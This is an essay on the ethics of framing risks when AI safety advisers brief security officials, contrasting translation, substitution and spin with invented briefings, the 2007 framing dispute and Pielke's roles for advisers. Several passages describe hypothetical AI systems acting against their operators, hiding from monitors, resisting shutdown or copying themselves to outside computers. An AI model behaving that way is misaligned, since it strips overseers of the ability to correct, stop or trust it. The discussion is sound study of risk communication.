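# When an expert adviser can honestly recast a risk in the listener's own terms

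## What it means to put a risk in a listener's own terms

Experts who advise governments often describe a danger in the vocabulary of the person they are briefing. A climate scientist talks about crop insurance and borrowing costs at a finance ministry, and about flooded docks at a naval headquarters. Both accounts can be accurate, but the scientist has chosen what to say based on what the listener already worries about, and so has some power over what the listener believes afterward. Scholars of political communication study such choices as framing, which some critics regard as a form of manipulation.

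People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) face this problem. Many of them most fear loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer stop, limit or reverse what an AI system does. The national security officials they brief are usually more familiar with misuse, which is harm people do using AI as a tool, for example in a cyber or biological attack. An adviser with forty minutes of such an official's time has to decide how far to explain loss of control in terms of misuse.

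### Frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. For example, a nurse can present the same flu jab as protection for the patient or for the patient's elderly mother. A patient who is indifferent to one presentation may accept the jab after hearing the other.

The political scientists Druckman and Lupia (2016) distinguish two kinds of frame in *Using Frames to Make Scientific Communication Effective*. An emphasis frame highlights some true aspects of an issue and leaves others in the background. An estate agent uses one when describing a flat as three minutes from the station without mentioning the train noise. Druckman and Lupia's own example is news coverage that presents nanotechnology in terms of its scientific and economic benefits, which may lead readers to think mainly about those benefits and so support the research. An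 equivalence frame is one of several logically equivalent ways to state a fact, such as "95% fat free" or "5% fat" on a yoghurt label.

The difference between the two kinds of frame matters for honesty. A shopper who reads "95% fat free" can work out that the yoghurt is 5% fat, so either wording gives the same information, even if one sells more yoghurt. A buyer who hears only about the station cannot work out how loud the trains are, and depends on the agent for the rest. Advisers use both kinds of frame. Describing a 10% chance of disaster as a 90% chance of none is an equivalence frame. Deciding which danger to spend the forty minutes on is a matter of emphasis, and Druckman and Lupia argue that anyone who has to compress a complicated subject must make some choice of that sort.

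### Translation, substitution and spin

Translating a risk means describing the same danger in the listener's vocabulary without changing its cause, size or likelihood. Suppose a hospital engineer believes that the backup generator has a one in five chance of failing in the next power cut. The engineer gives the finance director that same figure, explains what would make the generator fail, and sets out what a night without power would cost in emergency transfers and lawsuits.

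Substitution means talking about a different danger because the listener will accept it more readily. That danger is real, but the adviser considers it secondary. The engineer might know that the director is annoyed about fuel bills, and so talk only about how much diesel the old generator burns. It does burn too much, but the engineer doesn't care very much about that.

Spin means choosing or wording statements so that the listener draws a conclusion the speaker does not think the evidence supports. The engineer could mention that patients died last winter at two hospitals with this model of generator, while knowing that the generators had nothing to do with the deaths. The statement is true, so checking a briefing sentence by sentence is a poor way to catch spin.

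People easily confuse translation with substitution, and advisers can do so in their own work. Both use true statements and the listener's vocabulary. They differ in how the adviser ranks the dangers, which a transcript of the meeting may not show. The remedies also overlap, so an adviser can sincerely feel that the difference doesn't matter. The engineer wants a new generator either way. In the AI case, tighter security around a laboratory's most capable models would hinder a foreign spy who wants to steal one and might also hinder a model that copies itself to outside computers. An adviser can also slip from translation into substitution gradually. She explains loss of control with a cyber example because officials understand cyber, and by the third meeting she mentions only the example and not loss of control.

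It helps to ask what would resolve the adviser's worry. If someone fixed the fuel consumption, the engineer would still worry about the power cut. But the director, who has heard only about diesel, might reasonably tune the engine and keep the generator.

Spin is separate from this distinction because it concerns the conclusion the listener draws, not the choice of danger. An adviser can spin a translation by exaggerating it. It is harder to tell whether a substitution is also spin. The director may correctly conclude that the generator wastes fuel, but may also falsely conclude that fuel is the main thing wrong with it. The engineer never stated that second conclusion, and people disagree about whether the engineer is responsible for it.

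### Who briefs security officials about AI

Staff of the AI laboratories know most about unreleased models, and they work for companies that sell them. Researchers at think tanks write for officials as a profession. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington institute, runs a project that publishes policy briefs with recommendations for policymakers, paid for by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In its description of the project, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, the institute files "future misalignment or loss of control from agentic AI systems" under risks from AI capabilities relevant to national security, in the same entry as cyber operations, biological weapons and nuclear stability. (Misalignment is the researchers' word for a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend.)

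Campaigners and independent scientists also give briefings, though the best-documented recent examples are briefings to lawmakers. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported plans for a closed-door session in September 2026 where members of Congress would hear from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra. OpenAI was lobbying congressional offices for safety legislation in the same weeks.

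Government institutes that test AI models have no product to sell, but their staff can still come under pressure over what they say in briefings. The American institute, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worried that the centre might soften its findings in deference to the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money.

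The officials being advised have fairly specific responsibilities. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and helps secure the government's most sensitive networks. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, contains the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which describes its job as helping businesses, the public sector and individuals protect the online services and devices they depend on. At both agencies, a typical security problem begins with a person or a government that wants to break in.

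Officials' vocabulary comes from the questions their job requires them to ask: who the adversary is, what it can do, how much warning there would be, and how an attack would affect the things they protect. *Cyber chief*, a public warning from the British agency NCSC, fits this pattern. It describes attackers using AI to target critical infrastructure, gives a two-year period, and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

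The danger that most worries AI safety researchers does not require an adversary. A well-meaning company could train a system, the training could give it aims nobody chose, and the tests meant to detect those aims could miss them. Researchers therefore ask whether a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour outside them, and whether the people monitoring it would notice if it did not. They have no comfortable answer when an official begins by asking who the adversary is. Shared words can also mislead. "Capability" in a laboratory usually means what a model can do, whoever runs it, but an official hearing the word thinks of an opponent, because in a threat assessment it usually means what an opponent can do.

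Even so, some security officials already take loss of control seriously. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. People who answer such a survey may be unusually interested in the subject, so it is weak evidence about officials in general. But it gives advisers a reason not to assume that an official has never considered the idea.

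### The cryptography briefings of 2026

In a recent case, the wording of a finding changed as it passed from laboratory to government and then to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

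On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had "promptly reported" them to the US government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

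The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. In the advisory, written for a different audience and quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), NSA officials called the same discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. They added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they had the means. Yet on the same day, in a statement for the general reader, the NSA and two other US agencies mentioned cybercriminals and nation-states but judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

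These statements are consistent. If a foreign service stores intercepted messages now to read years later, a weakness that nobody can yet exploit is harmless to most people this week but urgent for anyone whose secrets must last a decade. Each text emphasizes a different part of that picture, so each is an emphasis frame. The British agency divided its listeners similarly. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who had learned of the discovery through classified channels, told journalists that the public need not worry about their bank accounts, since exploiting it would remain a matter for national security. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) also reported that he insisted the existing deadlines for changing over were not optional.

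Outsiders who read several warnings at once had a harder time, because they had to reconcile accurate statements meant for separate audiences. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the NSA did not name the companies or the affected algorithms. The agency told operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out that the guidance contained no claim that anyone had broken them. By 3 December the trade press was reporting confusion. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised upgrading quickly.

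This case is easier, though, than briefing officials on loss of control. A flaw in encryption is already a security problem in the official's sense, because there are adversaries who want to exploit it and secrets they could steal, so very little is lost in translating it. With loss of control, the adviser has to convey a danger that may not involve an adversary.

### Three briefings

An example with invented numbers makes the choices easier to compare. An AI safety adviser is about to brief a senior national security official. The adviser puts the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years at 10% from loss of control and 2% from an AI-assisted biological attack. This 10% is unrelated to the survey of officials. If the two catastrophes are about equally bad, the biological attack accounts for 2 of the 12 percentage points of risk that worry the adviser, or a sixth.

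In Briefing A the adviser describes loss of control in the official's vocabulary. The adviser says that within ten years a developer at home or abroad could deploy an AI system with the capability to act against its operators, hide this from the people monitoring it and keep running when they try to shut it down. Warning might be short, the consequences could be catastrophic, and the adviser puts the chance at about 10%. The adviser intends this as a translation. But an official who hears of a hostile capability may well picture a hostile government behind it, though the adviser mentioned none. Has the translation then preserved the adviser's account of what causes the danger, and if not, how much must the adviser do to correct the official's picture?

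Briefing B, which covers only the biological attack, is a case of substitution. The adviser gives the honest figure of 2%, describes the danger accurately and answers every question about it, but leaves out loss of control because the official would probably find it far-fetched and stop listening. Whether an adviser may leave out a danger five times as likely as the one discussed might depend on what the official asked about, biological weapons or the gravest risks from AI, or on what kind of advice the adviser had agreed to give.

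In Briefing C, the adviser claims that a rival state is close to building an AI system able to disable a power grid unaided, but doubts that this is true. By the definition above this is spin, and perhaps plain falsehood. The adviser may still have a decent motive, since an alarmed official might fund security and monitoring that would also reduce the risk of losing control. Can that result excuse the claim? It also matters how strongly the adviser doubts the claim and whether the official is told about the doubt, because security officials expect to hear about worst cases, including ones that the person describing them thinks unlikely.

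## The case for tailoring a message to its audience

An adviser with forty minutes cannot teach an official everything researchers know about AI. Druckman and Lupia defend framing on the grounds that attention is limited. They cite a common estimate that a person can attend to between five and nine "chunks" of information at once, where a chunk is an idea the person can recall without further effort to understand it. Any complex science contains far more than nine facts, so anyone explaining it has to leave most of them out, which they call an act of compression.

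Researchers do much of their selecting before anyone prepares a talk. A researcher who studies ocean temperatures chooses where and when to measure, how large a stretch of ocean each figure covers, and which statistical model to run. The speaker then decides what to describe first, what to put in a footnote, and what to leave out. In *The ethics of expert communication* (2023), the philosopher Hugh Desmond imagines a scientist who tries to avoid these choices by reading out every article on a subject, line by line. Even that scientist would first have to decide which articles were on the subject.

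Even an adviser who tries to "just give them the facts" has to choose what to emphasize. An adviser who refuses to tailor a briefing on loss of control will most likely emphasize what interests other AI researchers, such as how a training method shapes a model's aims, and the official will sit through a talk meant for somebody else. Desmond gives the example of a virologist addressing biotech entrepreneurs, insurance actuaries and politicians. The entrepreneurs want to know what they could sell, the actuaries how often a rare disease will need costly treatment, and the politicians, perhaps, how to promote public health while protecting public finances. The virologist can base all three talks on the same research without distorting it.

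If this argument is right, an adviser can't claim to have used no frame and so made no choice. The argument doesn't show that every selection is acceptable, though. An estate agent has to leave out most of the facts about a flat, but doesn't have to leave out the trains.

### How emphasis changes an attitude

Researchers often describe emphasis framing with a simple model of attitudes:

A = Σ wᵢvᵢ

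Here A is a person's overall attitude to an option. Each i is a consideration that bears on it, vᵢ is how well the option scores on that consideration, and wᵢ is the weight the person gives it. The weights add up to 1. Nobody has these numbers in their head, but the model separates two things a speaker can change, the scores and the weights.

Suppose a government is considering a programme to monitor sewage for dangerous new germs. On a scale from −10 to +10, an official gives it +8 for defence, because it would give early warning of a biological attack, +6 for health, because it would also catch ordinary outbreaks, and −4 for cost. She has spent her career controlling budgets, so she gives cost a weight of 0.5, health 0.3 and defence 0.2. Her overall attitude is (0.2 × 8) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.5 × −4) = 1.4, which is lukewarm.

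An adviser then presents the programme as a matter of national security. The official's weights move to 0.5 for defence, 0.2 for health and 0.3 for cost, and her attitude rises to 4.0. A treasury colleague who wanted to stop the programme could lower it by talking only about the deficit.

| | Weight on defence (+8) | Weight on health (+6) | Weight on cost (−4) | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any briefing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
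| After a security frame | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| After a budget frame | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1.8 |

The scores are the same in every row. The official has learned nothing new about what the programme would do or cost, yet she has gone from lukewarm to keen, or to opposed.

If the adviser had instead exaggerated the programme's score for defence to +10 and left the listener's weights alone, her attitude would have risen only from 1.4 to 1.8. In this example, a truthful change of emphasis shifts her attitude much more than a lie would, which is a reason to examine emphasis as closely as accuracy.

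Accurate scores limit how far a frame can shift an attitude. Because the weights add up to 1 and none is negative, the attitude can't go above the best score or below the worst. No frame can make a programme look good to someone who correctly sees that it is bad on every count. But most policies are good in some ways and bad in others. Here the limits are −4 and +8, so a framer can still shift the attitude a great deal.

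### When a change of weights respects the listener

Suppose the official is responsible for defence against biological attack and had thought sewage monitoring was the health ministry's job. The adviser points out that it would detect an attack days before hospitals did. The official now gives defence more weight because she sees that the programme bears on her own work. She would probably still do so after a night's sleep and after hearing the treasury's side.

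The adviser could instead book the meeting for the morning after an anthrax scare, dwell on the scare, and hope she signs before the alarm wears off. Her weights might move to exactly the same numbers, in which case the model would represent both cases identically. The cases differ in whether she would stand by her new weights if she knew how and why the adviser had changed them.

Desmond similarly distinguishes a persuader, who makes listeners better able to make an informed decision about their own goals, from a manipulator, who tries to control the decision, for instance by withholding crucial information. He also cites a definition in which manipulators hide their real aims.

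Withholding information is not always manipulation, though. Desmond describes a fire at a crowded rock concert, where announcing the fire could start a stampede. If the organisers tell the crowd that a band member has fallen ill, they manipulate people, even if they mean well. If they say that there is no time to explain and ask the crowd to trust them and leave, Desmond thinks this could count as persuasion. The crowd doesn't learn of the fire in either case, but in the second people know that the organisers are holding something back and can decide whether to trust them. An adviser could do the same by telling an official, "There is another danger I rate higher, and I am leaving it for a second meeting."

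According to Druckman and Lupia, listeners tend to believe a speaker who seems to share their interests and to know something useful that they don't. This depends on the listener's impression, whether or not it is correct. An adviser who talks fluently about adversaries and warning times seems to share the official's concerns. The official gains a useful source if the adviser does share them, but may be trusting the adviser on a false basis if the adviser is privately worried about something else.

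### The dispute over "Framing Science"

Scientists argued publicly about tailoring messages to audiences in the spring of 2007, after *Science* published *Framing science*, a short essay by Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, and Chris Mooney, a journalist. Nisbet and Mooney (2007) thought many scientists wrongly believed that controversy would fade if people understood the technical details. If that were so, Americans' views on climate change should have converged as the evidence grew stronger. But a survey that January found that 23% of college-educated Republicans attributed global warming to human activity, compared with 75% of college-educated Democrats. Nisbet and Mooney explained the gap by arguing that people have little time for the news and use their political and religious values to decide what to pay attention to and accept. They urged scientists to frame their work so that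 different audiences could see why it mattered to them, "without misrepresenting" it.

One of Nisbet and Mooney's examples was embryonic stem cell research. Patient advocates talked about social progress, meaning hope for millions of Americans, and about economic competitiveness. Opponents talked about scientists "playing God" and destroying human life. Nisbet and Mooney believed that the advocates' message helped raise public support for funding between 2001 and 2005. The polls they cite can show that support rose during the campaign, but that is weak evidence that the campaign caused the rise.

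The example fits the weighted-sum model well. Somebody could agree that the research might lead to treatments and that it destroys embryos, and still not know whether to support it. The two sides mostly disagreed about how much each consideration should count. Neither side needed to say anything false, but a voter who heard only one would have been badly informed.

Many scientists disliked the essay, particularly its advice that they should often "strategically avoid emphasizing the technical details". In *Framing*, the biologist PZ Myers (2007) replied that evidence was one of scientists' greatest strengths, and that if they stopped explaining how they knew things, they would become "guys with suits who have opinions". A lay reader added that science without the data is just assertion, which the public has to take on authority. The same objection applies to Briefing A, because an official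 who hears "about 10%" without learning where the number came from can only decide whether the adviser seems trustworthy.

The biochemist Larry Moran (2007), in *What is framing*, attacked Nisbet's list of successful frames. The list included "death tax" (the Republican name for the estate tax), "frankenfood" (Greenpeace's name for genetically modified food) and "teach the controversy" (a slogan of opponents of teaching evolution). Moran called such examples "misleading and highly deceptive spin" and asked why scientists should imitate them. He had a point, because "frankenfood" invites shoppers to conclude that the food is monstrous without making a claim anyone could check.

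*Has Science Been Framed?* (2007), an article from the University of California, San Francisco, raises a different worry. It quotes a blogger who said that scientists criticize exaggeration within science, and asked what comparable checks there were in television, magazines and pulpits. A private briefing may have even fewer checks, because the people who would object are usually not in the room.

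The pseudonymous blogger Orac (2007) defended Nisbet and Mooney in *Fear of the frame*, arguing that scientists already frame their work every day, only for audiences other than the public. A doctor who treats breast cancer supported them with a more vivid example in the comments under Moran's post. Each week the doctor had fifteen to thirty minutes to explain decades of research to a newly diagnosed woman so that she could choose between treatments. The main alternative the doctor could see was to tell her what to do. This is probably the best example in the dispute, because the doctor frames the science so that the patient can decide. It is also an easy case, since doctor and patient both want to treat the cancer.

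Nisbet argued in Big Think's *What the Discovery Institute Understood about Framing* (2007) that "framing doesn't have to mean accenting false information". The Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design as an alternative to evolution, had used framing to spin the science, but he thought scientists could use the same knowledge of audiences and remain true to the evidence. Mooney made the same point to a reporter for the Columbia Journalism Review's *Just the Facts, and Opinions Too* (2007), saying that "reframing is not the same as spinning." Nisbet also warned scientists against going beyond the evidence. When some people claimed that global warming was making hurricanes more intense, which was then still uncertain, conservatives accused them of alarmism, and the public found it easy to fall back on party loyalty.

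This answers the charge of falsehood, but it does less to answer a worry about changing the subject. In an *NPR* interview that year, Nisbet advised scientists to recast climate change in ways that were true to the science even though "you're not talking about the science". He suggested comparing it to credit card debt that one generation runs up and the next must pay. That is a translation, because the comparison helps explain the danger of climate change. He also suggested talking to business leaders about the market for new technology, so that readers of the *Wall Street Journal* might start to care about global warming because "there might be investment potential here". This is closer to substitution, because an investor who supports clean energy for the profits has no reason to keep supporting it if oil becomes more profitable. Nisbet recommended both in the same answer and did not distinguish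 them.

His advice about catastrophe is also awkward for people who worry about AI. One frame he identified in debates about science is runaway technology, as in Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster. He told NPR that the real danger for a new field such as nanotechnology was that the public would get stuck with this frame. Avoiding it is reasonable for a nanotechnologist who thinks the work is mostly safe. But an adviser who fears losing control of AI thinks the technology might literally run out of control, and could avoid the frame only by not mentioning the danger.

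Some of the advice still applies. Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, adds that frightening appeals tend to produce fatalism if people don't also hear what they can do about the threat. An adviser can describe a catastrophe without overstating the evidence for it and list what the official's agency could do about it.

### Would the three briefings meet Nisbet's conditions?

Nisbet later proposed four ethical conditions for framing. He developed them in a 2009 book chapter, which he summarized in the Breakthrough Institute's *America's Honest Brokers*, and restated them in an essay that the climate scientist Judith Curry quotes at length in *The ethics of framing science*. He wrote them for public controversies, but they can also be applied to the three invented briefings. Briefing A describes loss of control in security language, B covers only a biological attack, and C warns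 of a rival's AI weapon that the adviser doubts exists.

The first condition is that experts should exchange views with their audience and not simply lecture it. This helps Briefing A considerably, because the main risk there is that the official will picture a hostile government behind the hostile system. An adviser who asks, "Who do you imagine doing this?" can quickly discover and correct this. Briefing B only appears to meet the condition, because the adviser answers every question about biological attack but the official is unlikely to ask about a danger that nobody has mentioned. Briefing C works only until the official asks how confident the adviser is. An honest answer would turn it into a discussion of a worst case, which is a legitimate subject for a briefing.

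Nisbet's second condition is openness about values. Experts should state the values behind a policy recommendation and not claim that science alone dictates the policy. The biologist E. O. Wilson was similarly candid in a book about conservation that Nisbet admires. Wilson wrote it as an open letter to a Baptist minister, acknowledged that as an atheist he might hold different beliefs about the origin of the Earth, and appealed to their shared respect for nature.

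The adviser could make Briefing A meet this condition by adding a sentence or two to explain why a 10% chance of catastrophe justifies spending money now and to admit wanting the official to spend it. Briefing B is harder to judge because the adviser has concealed an important belief about the world, that loss of control is five times as likely as a biological attack, and this isn't obviously a value. Read strictly, Nisbet's condition doesn't require the adviser to reveal it. On a broader reading, an adviser should disclose whatever is driving the advice, so Briefing B fails. The adviser could fix this by admitting, "This is not the danger that worries me most," but the official would then ask which danger is.

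The third condition is accuracy, which Nisbet applies to both issue advocates and honest brokers. They must respect uncertainty and avoid exaggeration and false balance (treating a fringe view as the equal of a well-supported one). Briefing C fails. Briefing A passes if the adviser presents 10% as a personal estimate and mentions that other experts would give quite different figures. Briefing B passes because everything in it, including the 2%, is honest.

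The last condition forbids denigration. Nisbet was thinking of scientists who attack religion or call a political party "anti-science", and none of the three briefings does this. A careless adviser might still break the rule by suggesting that the official's colleagues who doubt the danger are ignorant. The official may then defend them and stop listening to the argument.

Together, the conditions clearly exclude C and allow A with a few additions. Whether they allow B depends on how much one takes the word "values" to imply.

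### Relevance as a duty

Nisbet allows experts to tailor their messages within certain limits. Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, go further and make relevance to the audience one of five ethical principles, alongside honesty, precision, transparency about process, and specifying how uncertain the conclusions are. On this view, an adviser who gives an accurate and precise briefing that the official can't use has fallen short ethically.

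Keohane and colleagues hold that some of the five principles matter in themselves, while others are only means to an end and can be traded against one another. Precision and relevance often require such a trade-off. A full account of how an estimate was made, with its ranges and assumptions, may be more precise than a single sentence but less useful to someone who must decide by Friday.

Desmond discusses a famous case of this tension. When the climate scientist James Hansen testified before the US Congress in 1988, he said he was 99% sure that greenhouse warming was causing a lasting rise in temperatures. Other scientists complained that he had not properly conveyed the uncertainty in the climate models of the day. Hansen thought he had described the science accurately. Atmospheric carbon dioxide had risen from 280 parts per million in the nineteenth century to 350, and he found it inconceivable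 that this was having no effect on the climate. He was right about the warming, but his critics could fairly say that this did not mean he had shown lawmakers how strong the evidence was at the time.

Caution can also mislead. Keohane and colleagues examine how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, dealt with sea-level rise in its Fourth Assessment. Scientists were very unsure how quickly the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might disintegrate, so the panel reported incomplete values for future sea-level rise, and some readers may have underestimated the risk. An engineer planning a sea wall could have mistaken the top of the published range for the worst case.

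An AI adviser could make the same mistake for equally scholarly reasons. Estimates of loss of control rest heavily on judgment, so a careful adviser might brief only on dangers with better data. If the official hears nothing about loss of control, she may assume that the adviser considered it and found it small. The principles of relevance and of specifying uncertainty both count against that omission. The adviser can say that the danger may be large and that nobody can measure it well.

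### What accuracy leaves open

Defenders of tailoring have a good answer to the claim that framing is dishonest in itself, and their insistence on accuracy rules out Briefing C. They say much less about which danger an adviser should discuss. A test of accuracy applies only to what the adviser says, so it doesn't cover a danger the adviser never mentions. In the weighted-sum model, a consideration the official has never heard of has a weight of zero.

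Elabbar (2023), in a prize essay on scientific advice, doubts that the principle of leaving the decision to the official can guide advisers very far. He compares an adviser to a museum curator, who decides what goes on display before any visitor arrives. Visitors can make up their own minds about the exhibits, but they can't judge what the curator left in storage. Elabbar would have advisers ask whether they are distributing knowledge justly, which at least requires them to defend their selection.

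The selection in Briefing B could easily decide what the official funds. Suppose she can afford only one of two programmes. Screening synthetic DNA orders would halve the risk of a biological catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. Better monitoring of AI systems would cut the risk from loss of control by a fifth, from 10% to 8%. By the adviser's own estimates, the monitoring removes twice as much risk. But the official has heard a careful and accurate briefing about biological attack, so she pays for the screening.

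## The honest broker and the duties of an adviser's role

Whether the official can fairly complain about that briefing depends partly on what role she thought the adviser had. If she had invited a campaigner for DNA screening, she would have expected to hear about DNA screening and could have asked someone else about other dangers. But if she had asked a neutral expert for the gravest risks from AI, she would have taken the expert's silence about loss of control to mean that it posed little risk. Some scholars of scientific advice therefore judge an adviser's honesty largely by the role the adviser openly takes.

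Some invented probabilities show how much the role can matter. Suppose the official has heard of loss of control and thinks it equally likely that the adviser does or doesn't consider it serious. A neutral expert who considered it serious would mention it 95% of the time, and one who didn't would never raise it. If the expert finishes without a word on the subject, the chance that the expert privately considers it serious is

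(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%

A campaigner for DNA screening tends to keep to DNA screening, and would mention a belief in loss of control only 20% of the time. After the same silence, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

The expert's silence leaves the listener nearly certain, while the campaigner's barely changes her estimate. If the campaigner poses as a neutral expert, the listener's estimate ends up at 5% when it should be 44%, even though everything she heard may have been true.

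An adviser's role is also practical to check, because the adviser can state it in one sentence, such as "I work for a group that wants this law passed," whereas nobody can list everything a briefing leaves out.

### Pielke's four roles

The best-known account of advisers' roles is *The Honest Broker*, a 2007 book by the American political scientist Roger Pielke. According to a critical review in American Scientist (2008), he built it from two disagreements, one about science and one about democracy. On the linear model of science, knowledge has to come before action and sometimes dictates what to do. On the stakeholder model, science that bears on policy is not free of values, and the needs of the people who will use it should influence how researchers produce it. In the view of democracy that Pielke names after James Madison, the fourth US president, interest groups compete and experts join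 in like anyone else. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts set out the choices so that somebody else can decide. Combining the two views of science with the two views of democracy gives four roles.

| | Experts compete like other interests (Madison) | Experts clarify the choices (Schattschneider) |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear model of science** | Pure scientist | Science arbiter |
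| **Stakeholder model of science** | Issue advocate | Honest broker |

Pielke illustrates the four roles with a visitor from out of town who asks where to eat. A pure scientist explains only what makes a healthy diet. A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, as a hotel concierge would. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An honest broker describes all the restaurants in town, including some the visitor might not have thought of.

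An adviser can be honest in any of the four roles. In the last chapter of the book, Pielke (2007, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*) writes that issue advocates have "a noble role in any democracy". He objects to stealth issue advocacy, in which advocates call themselves pure scientists or science arbiters while using their scientific authority to win a policy argument. To extend his example, a concierge might answer the visitor's question about hygiene ratings accurately, but mention only the ratings that favour a cousin's restaurant. The visitor would have discounted the same advice from the cousin.

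According to the American Scientist review, Pielke also scorns experts who haven't admitted, even to themselves, that they are advocates. AI safety staff could be among them. Someone who has worried about loss of control for ten years may feel they are just describing the facts in a briefing that ends with a call for stricter testing of models.

Stealth issue advocacy and substitution often go together, but a stealth advocate hides a preference for some policy, while an adviser who substitutes one danger for another hides a belief about which is worse. An adviser could give Briefing B without wanting any particular policy. But an adviser who chose its subject because officials alarmed by it would also support tighter control of AI laboratories would be doing both.

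### Tornadoes and abortion

Pielke thinks different occasions call for different roles. He asks readers to imagine sitting in an auditorium with fifty other people when someone shouts that a tornado is coming. The group has to decide whether to go down to the basement. Everyone wants to live, so they mainly need to know where the tornado is, how fast it is moving and how strong it is. He then imagines the same group deciding whether to permit abortion in their community. New information would not bring the two sides together, because they disagree about what matters.

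In the tornado case, a science arbiter is very useful, but an honest broker who laid out the full range of options during the emergency would not be. More generally, Pielke recommends acting as a pure scientist or science arbiter where people agree on goals and uncertainty is low. Where either condition fails, he recommends that experts choose openly between advocating and brokering. He argues that experts who treat abortion politics as tornado politics encourage people to hide their political preferences in arguments about science.

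Loss of control is like the tornado in that hardly anybody wants it to happen. But there is no radar for it, only personal estimates like the adviser's 10%. The possible responses also have drawbacks that people weigh differently. Slowing AI development might delay useful medicines or help a rival state catch up, so an official could accept the 10% and still oppose slowing down. On Pielke's account, then, an adviser shouldn't present a recommendation to slow down as though it followed from the forecast. The adviser can argue for it openly or present it alongside the alternatives.

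### "Science communicators" and committees

Pielke makes two claims that are directly relevant to recasting a risk for a particular listener. Both appear in his online introduction to his framework, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, which has the same title as the book's last chapter.

Pielke warns experts against calling themselves "science communicators" who only want to improve public debate. Every role involves communication, so the label doesn't show whether the expert wants a particular outcome. He calls it "a good recipe for stealth issue advocacy" if the expert hasn't thought further about roles. An AI researcher creates the same problem by telling an official, "I'm just here to help you understand the technology." The official may take this as a promise of neutrality, but the researcher may mean only that the briefing will avoid jargon, and may then choose every example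 to support a bill.

This is a fair challenge to the defenders of tailoring, who say a lot about how an expert should speak and less about what the expert is there to do. A patient already understands the role of a doctor who explains breast cancer treatments, but officials at a defence ministry usually don't have the same understanding of a visiting AI safety researcher's role.

Pielke also claims that individuals find it very hard to act as science arbiters or honest brokers, particularly on heated political questions. Experts often disagree about the evidence and about which responses are possible, everyone has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. He thinks committees do both jobs best, ideally ones with recognized authority and good connections to policymakers.

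If he is right, a lone adviser with forty minutes should be slow to claim the role of honest broker. A committee might include a researcher who puts the chance of losing control at 10%, another who puts it below 1%, a specialist in biological weapons and someone who has run a security agency. The committee would be unlikely to accept a first draft of Briefing B, because the first researcher would ask what had happened to loss of control, whereas a lone adviser has no colleague to raise that question.

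Committees have failings too, as Bruce Smith pointed out in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), his review of Pielke's book. Pielke had accused the UN's climate panel of stealth issue advocacy and recommended broadly based committees as a safeguard, but Smith replied that the panel was already such a committee.

### Translation without advocacy

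Peter Gluckman, a former chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, has done much to make the honest broker a practical job. Gluckman, Bardsley and Kaiser complain in *Brokerage at the science–policy interface* (2021) that Pielke described ideal roles but said little about how to behave in them. They divide the work into two stages. In the first, evidence synthesis, experts from several disciplines assemble what researchers know, what they don't know and how sure they are. In the second, brokerage, someone conveys the result to policymakers in a form they can use.

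The broker explains science to officials and officials' needs to scientists. The broker makes sure that the evidence answers the official's need and that the official understands its implications. The broker also usually offers options rather than a single recommendation, admits the limits and unavoidable biases of the advice, and stays out of the final choice. Gluckman and colleagues also expect a broker to report dissenting views supported by some acceptable evidence. An AI adviser who believes the 10% figure would therefore have to explain fairly why other researchers think it is far too high.

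This account makes tailoring a duty, as Keohane and colleagues do. But the subject of the advice can change after the official's request, as one of the paper's examples shows. New Zealand's government wanted advice on houses contaminated with methamphetamine, and initially asked whether its contamination standards were appropriate. The advisers found that the real question was whether anyone needed to test the houses at all. Answering only the original question would have served the government badly.

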